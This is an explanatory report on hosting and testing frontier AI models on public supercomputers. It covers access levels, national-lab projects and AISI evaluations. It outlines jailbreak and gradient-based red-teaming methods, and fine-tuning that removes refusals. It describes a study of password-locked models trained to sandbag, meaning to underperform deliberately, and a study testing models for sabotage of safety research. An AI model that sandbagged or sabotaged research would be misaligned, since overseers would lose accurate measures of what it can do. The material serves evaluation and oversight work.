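# Publicly owned supercomputers as a place to test frontier AI models independently

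## What public supercomputers are and what testing a frontier model involves

A public supercomputer is a large shared computer owned or funded by a state and run by a national laboratory, university or public agency. Governments first built these machines for weapons research, weather forecasting and physics, and many of the newest ones use the same kind of chip that AI companies use. Private companies own almost all frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Outsiders test these models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but mostly on computers that the companies control.

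State-run machines might be able to host some of that work instead, such as testing models before release, deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and studying their internal computations. They may be suitable for some of these tasks but not others.

### The machines and their owners

A supercomputer consists of many separate computers, called nodes, that can work together on one problem. In machines suited to AI, most of the arithmetic happens on accelerator chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of multiplications at once. Isambard-AI is the most powerful supercomputer in the UK. It has 1,362 nodes with four chips each, 5,448 in all, and about 864 gigabytes of memory per node, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*.

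A fast network connects the nodes. AI needs it because the largest models do not fit in one node. A model made of a trillion numbers, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The chips holding its parts must exchange intermediate results for every word the model produces, and a slow connection would leave them idle. All the nodes also share the same storage, which on Isambard-AI totals nearly 25 petabytes, or 25 million gigabytes.

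Many research groups share a supercomputer through a queue. A user logs in remotely, writes a short script requesting a number of nodes for a number of hours, and submits it as a job. Scheduling software starts the job when enough nodes are free and stops it when its time runs out. The user must first have an allocation of machine time, which operators of AI machines usually count in GPU-hours (one accelerator chip for one hour). A ten-hour job on 16 nodes of Isambard-AI, which has four chips per node, would use 640 GPU-hours. This arrangement suits work that runs and then ends, such as a climate simulation, better than a program that must be available at any moment, such as a chatbot, though operators can set nodes aside for one.

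In the US, the Department of Energy (DOE) owns the largest public machines. Its *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that these held second, third and fourth place in the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, behind LineShine at China's national centre in Shenzhen and ahead of JUPITER in Germany. The ranking is a poor guide to who has the most computing power for AI, because entry is voluntary and AI companies mostly do not enter their machines. It also scores high-precision arithmetic, while AI can use much lower precision. Isambard-AI reaches about 200 petaflops (200 million billion operations a second) on traditional scientific work and over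 21 exaflops, roughly a hundred times as many, on AI work.

Contractors run 16 of the 17 DOE laboratories as federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), under rules that limit the outside work a laboratory may take. A company set up by the University of Chicago manages Argonne, for instance. The department keeps separate systems for open science, sensitive but unclassified information, and classified data, so a "DOE supercomputer" may be open to university researchers or closed to nearly everyone.

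The UK government funds Isambard-AI through its science department, and the University of Bristol runs it as part of the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing that academics and companies can apply to use. In the EU, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body formed by the Union and participating countries, buys large machines and owns them outright or together with the host country. A national centre operates each machine, as the Jülich Supercomputing Centre does for JUPITER.

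### Weights, inference and the three kinds of work

Putting a frontier model on a public supercomputer mainly means copying its weights there. Weights are the numbers that make up a model. Training adjusts them repeatedly, first until the model predicts text well and then until it follows instructions well. Running the trained model is called inference, which doesn't change the weights.

During inference, software splits the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into lists of numbers. Each layer of the model combines these numbers with its weights, producing intermediate results called activations. The model then outputs a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. If the score of token *i* is *z_i*, its probability is exp(*z_i*) divided by the sum of exp(*z_j*) over all tokens *j*. The software draws one token according to these probabilities,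 adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can do all this without the developer (the company that trained the model), and can also retrain the model to behave differently, so developers guard the weights closely.

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. An evaluator, a person or organisation that does not work for the developer, gives the model tasks, such as answering virology exam questions or breaking into a copy of a computer network, and scores the results. One common aim is to estimate uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. Good practice for this is still unsettled, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide open for comment until February ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's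 preferred term for AI). Evaluators often ask for a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. They usually have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators getting days rather than weeks, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. With only days, an evaluator can rerun existing tests but can seldom build new ones.

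Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or do harm, perhaps by wrapping a forbidden request in fiction or spreading it over several innocent-looking messages. Programs can do this too. The simplest vary a prompt at random and keep the variants that get closer to a forbidden answer. Stronger programs search directly for changes that work by using gradients, which measure how the model's output would shift if each input or weight changed slightly. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful search proves little, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who see only inputs and outputs have been unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a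 particular input sets off).

Interpretability research studies a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. For example, a researcher might record a model's activations while it reads thousands of true and false statements, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart from the activations alone. If the probe works, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations mid-computation and check whether the output changes. These methods could help with safety testing because a model may behave differently when the input looks like a test, and its answers alone may not reveal this.

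These activities overlap. Some of the strongest red-teaming attacks alter a model's activations directly, which requires the same tools as interpretability research.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The access a developer gives to the model determines which of these methods an evaluator can use. The standard terms for levels of access come from software testing.

An evaluator with black-box access can send inputs to the model and see only its outputs. This is enough to give the model a hundred hacking exercises and count how many it solves. Black-box access can extend beyond the public product. Charnock and colleagues include versions without safety training and versions whose input and output filters the evaluator can switch off.

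Grey-box access adds a view of some internals, such as the probabilities behind each token. Suppose the evaluator wants to know how often a model would give one particular dangerous answer, and the true rate is one in 10,000. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, since 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 is about 0.95. An evaluator who can read the probabilities multiplies those of the successive tokens and has the figure after a single pass. (The shortcut works for one exact wording. A dangerous answer that the model could phrase in a thousand ways still calls for sampling.)

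White-box access lets the evaluator see and change everything, including the weights. For example, the evaluator can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until it stops refusing, then measure what it can do. This shows what an attacker who stole the weights could get the model to do.

Published accounts define grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, and call access white-box only if the evaluator can also rewrite the formula that training minimises. Readers therefore need to check what an evaluator with "grey-box access" could actually do.

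Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement they call de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model, including fine-tuning, but cannot copy the weights. The developer could provide this through an interface to its own servers. The evaluator's level of access therefore does not depend on where the model runs. An evaluator could have almost complete access to a model that never leaves the company's data centre, or could be allowed only to type questions into one installed on a government computer. A thorough evaluator also wants records of the training data and the results of the developer's own tests, which have to come from the developer wherever the model runs.

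### Who does the testing now, and from where

Two government bodies do much of the official testing. One is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. The centre has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its tasks under the new name, but its published evaluations are better known under the old one.

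Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the institute reports an annual budget of £66 million and a technical staff of more than 100. It too depends on the goodwill of developers because it has no legal power to make them share a model, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) observes.

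AISI also has priority access to the AI Research Resource, the pool that includes Isambard-AI. That gives it a great deal of computing power but no frontier model to run. Developers usually keep the weights and run the model on their own servers, and the evaluator queries it over the internet. Exceptions include an OpenAI model installed on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

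The usual arrangement spares the developer from having to trust anyone else's security, and the evaluator from having to learn to run a very large, unfamiliar piece of software. But the developer also controls the conditions of the test. It sets the number of queries per minute, and a low limit can leave the evaluator with too few results for sound statistics. It can replace the model with a newer version halfway through. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, it can read the questions as they arrive, and Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a 2026 review of the field, adds that developers choose who gets access and that researchers who probe models risk losing it.

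### Independence from whom?

Most writing on independent testing is about independence from the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that evaluators should, at a minimum, keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits, and notes that many experts in the field own shares in frontier AI companies. A public supercomputer could make evaluators less dependent on the developer in practical ways. If the weights were on a machine that the developer does not run, the evaluator could keep the questions private, hold the model version fixed and repeat a test months later. The developer would still have to hand over the weights, by agreement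 or because a law required it.

Public ownership of a computer does not make the evaluator independent of the government. The state that owns the computer may also employ the evaluator, buy the model and want its own country's companies to succeed. CAISI's official tasks include acting as industry's main point of contact in the US government and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In November 2026 an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two unnamed former officials who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that findings might be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.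 *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends disclosure and recusal for financial conflicts of interest, but treats political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain, and calls for more research on them.

The evaluator does not have to own the machine, though. A university group or charity that belongs to neither the company nor the government could apply for time on Isambard-AI and test a model there. It would still need the state's permission to use the computer, and the AI Research Resource awards time partly on how well a project fits national priorities.

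## What national laboratories and public machines have done so far

Government computers already run frontier models, and government laboratories test them, but mostly in separate projects. Los Alamos National Laboratory runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer for weapons research. Nuclear specialists at the DOE began testing Anthropic's models in 2024, using a commercial cloud service.

Such projects can be compared by whether the model's weights were on a public machine, whether the purpose was to test the model, whether the testers chose the tests, and whether anyone published the results. An independent test on a public supercomputer would need to meet all four conditions, and most projects so far meet only some.

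### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) described the model as "o1 or another o-series model" and said Microsoft would help deploy it. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it. The three laboratories maintain the US nuclear arsenal for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the DOE. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that Venado would move to a classified network.

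Venado dates from 2024. It has 2,560 Nvidia chips, a little under half as many as Britain's Isambard-AI, which uses the same type.

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, according to Joshua Keating, who visited the lab in January 2026 and wrote Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. *The classified frontier* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Exponential View, retells the story and explains that someone had to carry the weights in because the lab's Venado supercomputer is on a classified network with no outside connection.

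That explanation does not quite fit the dates. Keating reports that Venado joined the secure network only in August, and that scientists had already used the model for a wide range of research by then. But OpenAI may have been preparing for the move, which the laboratory had planned since January. Keating also reports that the laboratory's computers are closed to the wider internet, which may have been a sufficient reason on its own.

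On 28 August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on the classified network. It said Venado's uses would include studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". Staff put questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as they would with a chatbot, and Keating was told that demand was overwhelming from the start.

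In all of this work, the laboratories are using the model rather than testing it. OpenAI had already released the model, o3, to the public in April 2025. The announcements do not say whether laboratory staff may look at its activations or fine-tune it. Both are technically possible because the weights are on the machine, but the agreement could rule them out. OpenAI also kept a role in the nuclear security work, which it said would involve "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. An evaluator who had to clear each use with the developer could not keep the tests private.

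Even so, the installation resolves some practical doubts about putting proprietary models on public machines. A leading developer let a copy of its weights leave its servers, and a public supercomputer ran the model for staff of three laboratories. Speed is a bigger problem, because at least three months passed between the agreement and the delivery, and evaluators testing a model before release often have only days. Much of that time may have been spent negotiating a first agreement, in which case later deliveries could be faster.

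The classified network is also an obstacle for outsiders. Keating reports that moving Venado onto it cut off several scientific projects that were using the machine. A university group without security clearances could not test a model there. Los Alamos planned two more AI supercomputers for the summer of 2026, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. Vision would be easier to open to outside evaluators.

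In a May 2026 letter to the leaders of Congress, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that the example of Venado at Los Alamos "remains the exception" and that the government had invested too little in comparable computers (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI would gain from such spending, so it is not neutral about the shortage. But the company would know where it had installed its models, and it had no obvious reason to omit any of those sites.

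Los Alamos also helped test OpenAI's models before the installation. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* mentions a joint study, announced in 2024, of the risks of using generative AI in a working laboratory. OpenAI says it worked with wet labs, which handle real biological material, to assess whether its most advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon. Los Alamos says it also helped assess o1's reasoning abilities. None of this work required a copy of the weights on Venado. For the biological work, Los Alamos had biologists and laboratory benches that an AI company would otherwise have to find elsewhere.

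### The testbeds at Livermore and other laboratories

The Department of Energy also sets aside computers for experiments, called testbeds, at seven national laboratories. They range from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes, and many are meant for trying out new kinds of chip. The department says its teams also use testbeds to red-team AI models, because they are a "neutral platform" that can handle sensitive data and large AI computations. It has offered the testbeds to several other agencies and collaborates on tests of risks such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

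The department's account is close to a description of independent testing on public machines, but no one can check it because the department does not name the models its teams tested or say what they found. The account is also out of date, since it still refers to the US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed CAISI in June 2025.

Lawrence Livermore developed two testbeds, Mjölnir and Stormbreaker, with the DOE office that handles cybersecurity for the energy sector. They are for electricity companies, equipment suppliers, laboratories and others who need to know whether an AI model is safe to use around a power grid.

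Users of Mjölnir, the Department of Energy's AI testbed, upload a model and then attack it. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reports that the testbed measures how vulnerable the model is to manipulation and to leaking information, so users can see which of several models is most robust and by how much. Uploading a model puts its weights on a government system, where the developer does not control the test. But users can upload only models whose weights they have. An electricity company, for example, could test a model it had trained itself or an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. It could not test a proprietary model from OpenAI or Anthropic unless the developer supplied the weights.

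Stormbreaker, an extension of Mjölnir, followed in July 2026. It tests language models and AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) in power systems and in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Ordinary benchmarks give every model the same fixed problems. DOE's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that this varies only the model, although an agent's success also depends on its instructions, its tools and the system it is working in.

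Stormbreaker offers two ways around this. In configuration transfer, testers change one or more parts of the set-up and measure the effect. For example, they might keep the same model and target network but remove a network-scanning tool. In limit discovery, they make a scenario harder step by step until the model fails. This gives a better idea of how close the model is to a dangerous ability than a single pass or fail does.

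Users of Stormbreaker can therefore largely shape their own tests. But the two announcements don't name any tested models, report any results, or state how large a model either testbed can hold. Livermore does run language models on its own premises. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026), a presentation on the laboratory's approach to AI, lists open-weight models among the services its computing centre hosts. Those models are there for people to use, and hosting them is not evidence that the laboratory tests them for dangerous abilities.

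### Nuclear red-teaming with Anthropic

The NNSA's work with Anthropic focused on testing from the beginning. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024) reported that agency staff had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April to see whether people could use it for dangerous nuclear purposes. Anthropic had released the model in March, so the first round took place after deployment. The agency later tested newer Claude models.

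According to Gault's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), an article for WIRED, the NNSA ran the tests in Amazon's cloud rather than on a supercomputer. It used a part of the cloud reserved for top-secret work, where the DOE already had servers. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment before. Secrecy mattered more than computing power for this kind of test, because a few dozen specialists typing questions need far fewer chips than a large training run, but they need a system where they may enter classified information.

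Secrecy is also why a government body had to do the work. Anthropic's staff could not write a good test for leaks of classified weapons designs without knowing the designs, which the NNSA could not share with them. The agency's staff could choose questions that the company was not allowed to see, which gave the agency more control over the tests than most evaluators have.

After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA built a filter for nuclear conversations. According to Anthropic, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept its classification level low enough to share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The company then generated artificial test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA,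 which checked them against the expected labels. This let them test the classifier without the agency revealing secrets or the company handing over its customers' conversations. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts. About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful (0.038 / 0.052). Out of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless.

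Zero false alarms in 80 attempts does not rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.7%. A classifier with that rate would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 80 harmless conversations, since 0.963^80 is about 0.05. Nearly all real conversations are harmless, so even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms. Anthropic found some when it began running the classifier on a share of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

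Anthropic's account gives results for the filter but not what the NNSA learned about Claude itself, such as whether any version gave useful help with a weapon or whether later versions were more dangerous than earlier ones. Much of that may be classified, and publishing a successful attack could help someone repeat it. But without these findings, the public cannot judge how serious the problem was. Gault notes that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea built its weapons without a chatbot's help.

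Anthropic has also worked with Pacific Northwest, another DOE laboratory. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers there used Claude to imitate cyberattacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, to help people who defend such plants. Here too, the laboratory provided specialist knowledge and a realistic place to apply it. National laboratories can offer both without having a model's weights, so a developer can use them while keeping control of its model.

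### What AISI does with public computing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has priority access to the AI Research Resource and the country's exascale programme, which is for machines that can do at least a billion billion operations a second. AISI values their combined computing at more than £1.5 billion, but that figure covers machines it shares with other users, so it doesn't measure how much AISI uses.

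The clearest account of what AISI does with its share is a talk summary in a draft conference programme, Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* (2026). Jason Gwartz of AISI writes that the institute has used Isambard-AI since the earliest pilots as a "critical part" of its safety research. The uses range from everyday coding to large training and fine-tuning jobs, and several of AISI's published papers relied on the machine. The summary does not mention hosting a developer's unreleased model.

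AISI also shares its machine time with outside researchers. Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded group, thanks the institute for access to Isambard-AI in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) and says the work was possible only because of this access. The group also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and grade answers with those companies' models, so a project that did its main computing on a public machine still relied on the developers for part of its work.

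Some websites claim a larger role for Isambard-AI. AI Tech Connect's *AISI on Isambard-AI* calls it AISI's "primary evaluation rig", but the first example it gives, a study of whether models would sabotage safety research, does not support the claim. That study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), does not name a machine. It tested four proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

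Two details suggest that AISI did not hold the weights. The testers could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5, and a developer can easily hide a model's reasoning from remote users. For one comparison, they had to use the released version of Opus 4.5 because of "availability issues" with the earlier version. An evaluator with its own copy would have had neither problem. The study was otherwise a good example of outside testing. AISI designed the scenarios, ran them on an unreleased model, found no sabotage and published the results.

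AISI's Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, explains how to build the systems that large-scale testing requires. One part covers connecting researchers to the companies whose models they call, including how to record those calls and control their cost. Another covers "supercomputer-scale inference" for hosting and studying the largest open-weight models. The announcement does not name a supercomputer, but it is consistent with the other evidence that AISI reaches proprietary models through their developers and can run open-weight models itself.

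*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an AISI study, shows what evaluators can do when they have a model's weights. It tested whether evaluators could catch a model that deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Black was due to present the work in the same session of the Isambard conference as Gwartz, so it probably ran on Isambard-AI, though the paper's acknowledgements do not mention the machine.

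The researchers split into two teams. One team prepared five models. It had trained some of them, based on Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to sandbag, meaning to do worse on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the team prove afterwards what these models could do. The rest were decoys that did not sandbag, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The other team did not know which models were which and had 160 person-hours to find out by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes on the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

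Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on one correct example of a task restored its full ability on that task. Some honest models improved as well, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding something. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for reasons of its own. They also had only ten models, including those in a trial round, and one team of testers. Fine-tuning was still the method that worked best, and evaluators who run a model on their own machine can use it without needing the developer to offer it.

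Work of this kind is limited to open-weight models as long as developers keep their other models to themselves. In 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyberattacks as proprietary frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A delay of half a year is probably acceptable for research on how models hide their abilities, but deciding whether to release a particular new model requires tests of that model.

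### Open-weight models on shared research machines

In the US, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers access to the insides of open-weight models that are too large to run on their own computers. Northeastern University leads the project with money from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, and uses GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. NDIF is mainly for interpretability research.

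A researcher writes a short program on an ordinary laptop, using a free software library called NNsight. The program picks out places inside the model and gives an instruction for each, such as saving one layer's activations or replacing them with activations from a different sentence. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF, where the model is already loaded. The server carries them out while the model processes the researcher's text, and returns only the values the researcher asked for.

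Many people can share one loaded copy of a model, which saves a great deal of hardware. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is far more than a single GPU can hold, and few university groups could keep enough GPUs running just to have the model available.

NDIF comes close to the de facto white-box access described earlier, but it doesn't have to keep the weights it hosts secret, because they are already public. Someone who can request any value inside a model could request its weights a piece at a time, and the developer of a proprietary model would want to prevent that before agreeing to a similar service.

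Simpler systems let researchers query a model but don't give them access to its internals. *FIRST* (2025) describes software that gives scientists access to AI models on research clusters through the same type of interface that OpenAI provides to its customers. When requests arrive, the software obtains nodes from the cluster and starts the model on them, which makes it easier to offer a chatbot on a machine built around a job queue. An evaluator could run many black-box tests through such an interface, but studying activations would need a system more like NDIF.

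European machines can host large open-weight models too. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a user guide from the Bulgarian supercomputer Discoverer, explains how to install the software, download a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot and run it as a job. The guide is about using the model, but a user who follows it has the weights and does not need Moonshot's help to test them. They would mainly need the operator's permission and enough machine time.

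### How the projects compare

Venado is the only one of these machines known to hold the weights of a proprietary frontier model, and Los Alamos installed that model for purposes other than testing it. The NNSA and AISI have tested proprietary models, but those tests either took place elsewhere or have no documented link to a public supercomputer. In the table, "not stated" means that the public accounts do not include the information.

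| Project | Weights on a public machine? | Purpose to test the model? | Testers chose the tests? | Results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | Yes | No, research use | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| DOE red-teaming on testbeds | Not stated for any named model | Yes | Not stated | No models or findings named |
| Mjölnir | Yes, users upload models | Yes | Partly, within what the testbed offers | None in the announcement |
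| Stormbreaker | Not stated | Yes | Yes, users vary the set-up | None in the announcement |
| NNSA and Anthropic | No, a top-secret commercial cloud | Yes | Yes | Only for the classifier |
| AISI's research-sabotage study | Not stated, probably no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AISI's sandbagging study | Probably, open-weight model only | Partly, mainly to test detection methods | Yes | Yes |
| NDIF | Yes, open-weight models only | Partly, interpretability research | Yes | Yes, by the researchers who use it |

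## Choosing the tests, the depth of access and the venue

Evaluators can run most safety tests on a model that stays on its developer's servers. Some tests require inspecting the model's internals or retraining it, which developers seldom let outsiders do. A copy of the weights on a public supercomputer would help most with these tests. Evaluators therefore need to decide what they want to find out, and how much access that requires, before looking for a machine.

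### What each test needs

The simplest test is a set of questions with known answers, such as multiple-choice problems in virology. A program sends each question to the model, checks the reply and calculates the share of correct answers. Black-box access is enough for this, provided the developer supplies a version of the model that does not refuse to answer.

The evaluator also needs to ask each question several times, because a model's output is partly random. If a model always gets half the questions on a 400-question test right and gets each of the others right half the time, its average score is 75%, but the score from a single run has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 400, or about 1.8 percentage points. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can see the probability of each word the model might produce can estimate its performance directly. In this example,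 one pass over the 400 questions would remove the random error. This works less well for reasoning models, because their answers depend on what they have just written, so the evaluator still has to sample many chains of reasoning.

In an agent task, the model works with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Software called scaffolding passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. The tools can run on a different computer from the model. An evaluator can keep a practice network on its own machine and query the model over the internet as it tries to break in, so black-box access is again enough. Developers already allow this before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that the company has supported outside tests of early checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered hacking,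 deception, long autonomous tasks and planning laboratory work.

Evaluators can interpret agent tests more easily if they can read the model's full written reasoning, because it can show whether the model tried and failed, refused the task or deliberately underperformed. They also benefit from knowing what scaffolding the developer uses, since poor scaffolding would make them underestimate what the finished product can do.

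Red-teaming of safeguards tests both the model's training to refuse and the separate classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. Testers can write jailbreaks with black-box access alone, but if they can also switch each classifier on and off, they can tell which layer blocked a request. Access to a classifier's score also lets them see whether a new wording came closer to getting through, which they can't tell from a "blocked" result alone. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with scores and lists of known weaknesses.

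The strongest automated attacks need deeper access because they use gradients or alter activations. But safeguards would be the hardest part of the product to move to a public supercomputer. A copy of the weights includes the model's training to refuse, but not the classifiers around it or the staff and software that watch for suspicious accounts. An evaluator who wants to know what a criminal could do with the released product should therefore test it on the developer's servers.

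Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model does not show when asked. The evaluator collects some correct solutions to a type of problem, trains the model briefly on them, then tests it on new problems of the same type. The developer can offer this without releasing the weights by letting the evaluator upload examples and running the training on its own servers. Companies have sold fine-tuning to ordinary customers in this way. An evaluator would need a version that accepts examples about weapons or hacking, and the developer would be able to read those examples. Some methods also change the loss function, the formula that training minimises, which a standard fine-tuning service does not allow. For instance, an evaluator might penalise any change in the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, to bring out one ability without affecting the others.

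Interpretability research requires access to the model's activations, and often the ability to change them. Activations take up so much space that it is practical to analyze them close to the model. In a model with 100 layers and 16,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, the activations for a single token take up 3.2 megabytes, and those for a million tokens take up 3.2 terabytes. A researcher can either work on the machine that holds the weights or send instructions to it and get back only the results, as users of the National Deep Inference Fabric do. Developers may hesitate to allow either because, as Charnock and colleagues warn, someone with activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

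An evaluator with the de facto white-box access described earlier could run all of these tests without holding the weights. But in practice the evaluator depends on the features the developer has chosen to build, and new research methods often need features that nobody anticipated.

### The access levels AL1 to AL3

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a standard way to describe access. They separate access to the model from information about the model and time to test it, which an evaluator also needs.

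The information falls into four groups: the model's training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. A developer can disclose a little or a lot in each group. On test results, for example, it might only confirm that its findings do not contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. A more open developer would describe its methods and sample sizes, and the most open would hand over full reports and transcripts.

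Outside evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days. AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception and sabotage, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems. Longer periods delay the release, and the developer may keep changing the model during testing, so the version that outsiders tested may differ from the one the public gets.

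Charnock and colleagues combine the three kinds of access into levels, each including everything in the one before. The last row of the table matches the levels to the tests described above.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Outputs and full reasoning; earlier checkpoints; a version without refusal training; filters that the evaluator can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks words; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with any loss function; direct access to the filters |
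| Information | Instructions and tools given to the model; sensitive topics in the training data; design and performance of safeguards | Settings used when the model runs; detailed methods of the developer's own tests | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
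| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with a significant jump in ability | Models with a very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |
| Tests it allows | Question sets, agent tasks, hand-written jailbreaks | Fine-tuning for hidden ability, estimates of rare answers | Interpretability research, attacks that use gradients |

Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. The levels describe what evaluators could have, which is often more than they get. An evaluator who gets one week does not reach AL1, however good the access to the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could easily provide AL2, because interfaces and contracts can handle the remaining security risks. They found no case of outsiders using white-box methods on a proprietary model, but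 they relied on public documents and may have missed private arrangements.

The levels are also a little inconsistent about activations. The paper counts viewing activations as grey-box access but does not include this in AL2. Anyone planning interpretability research should therefore ask for AL3 or specifically for activations.

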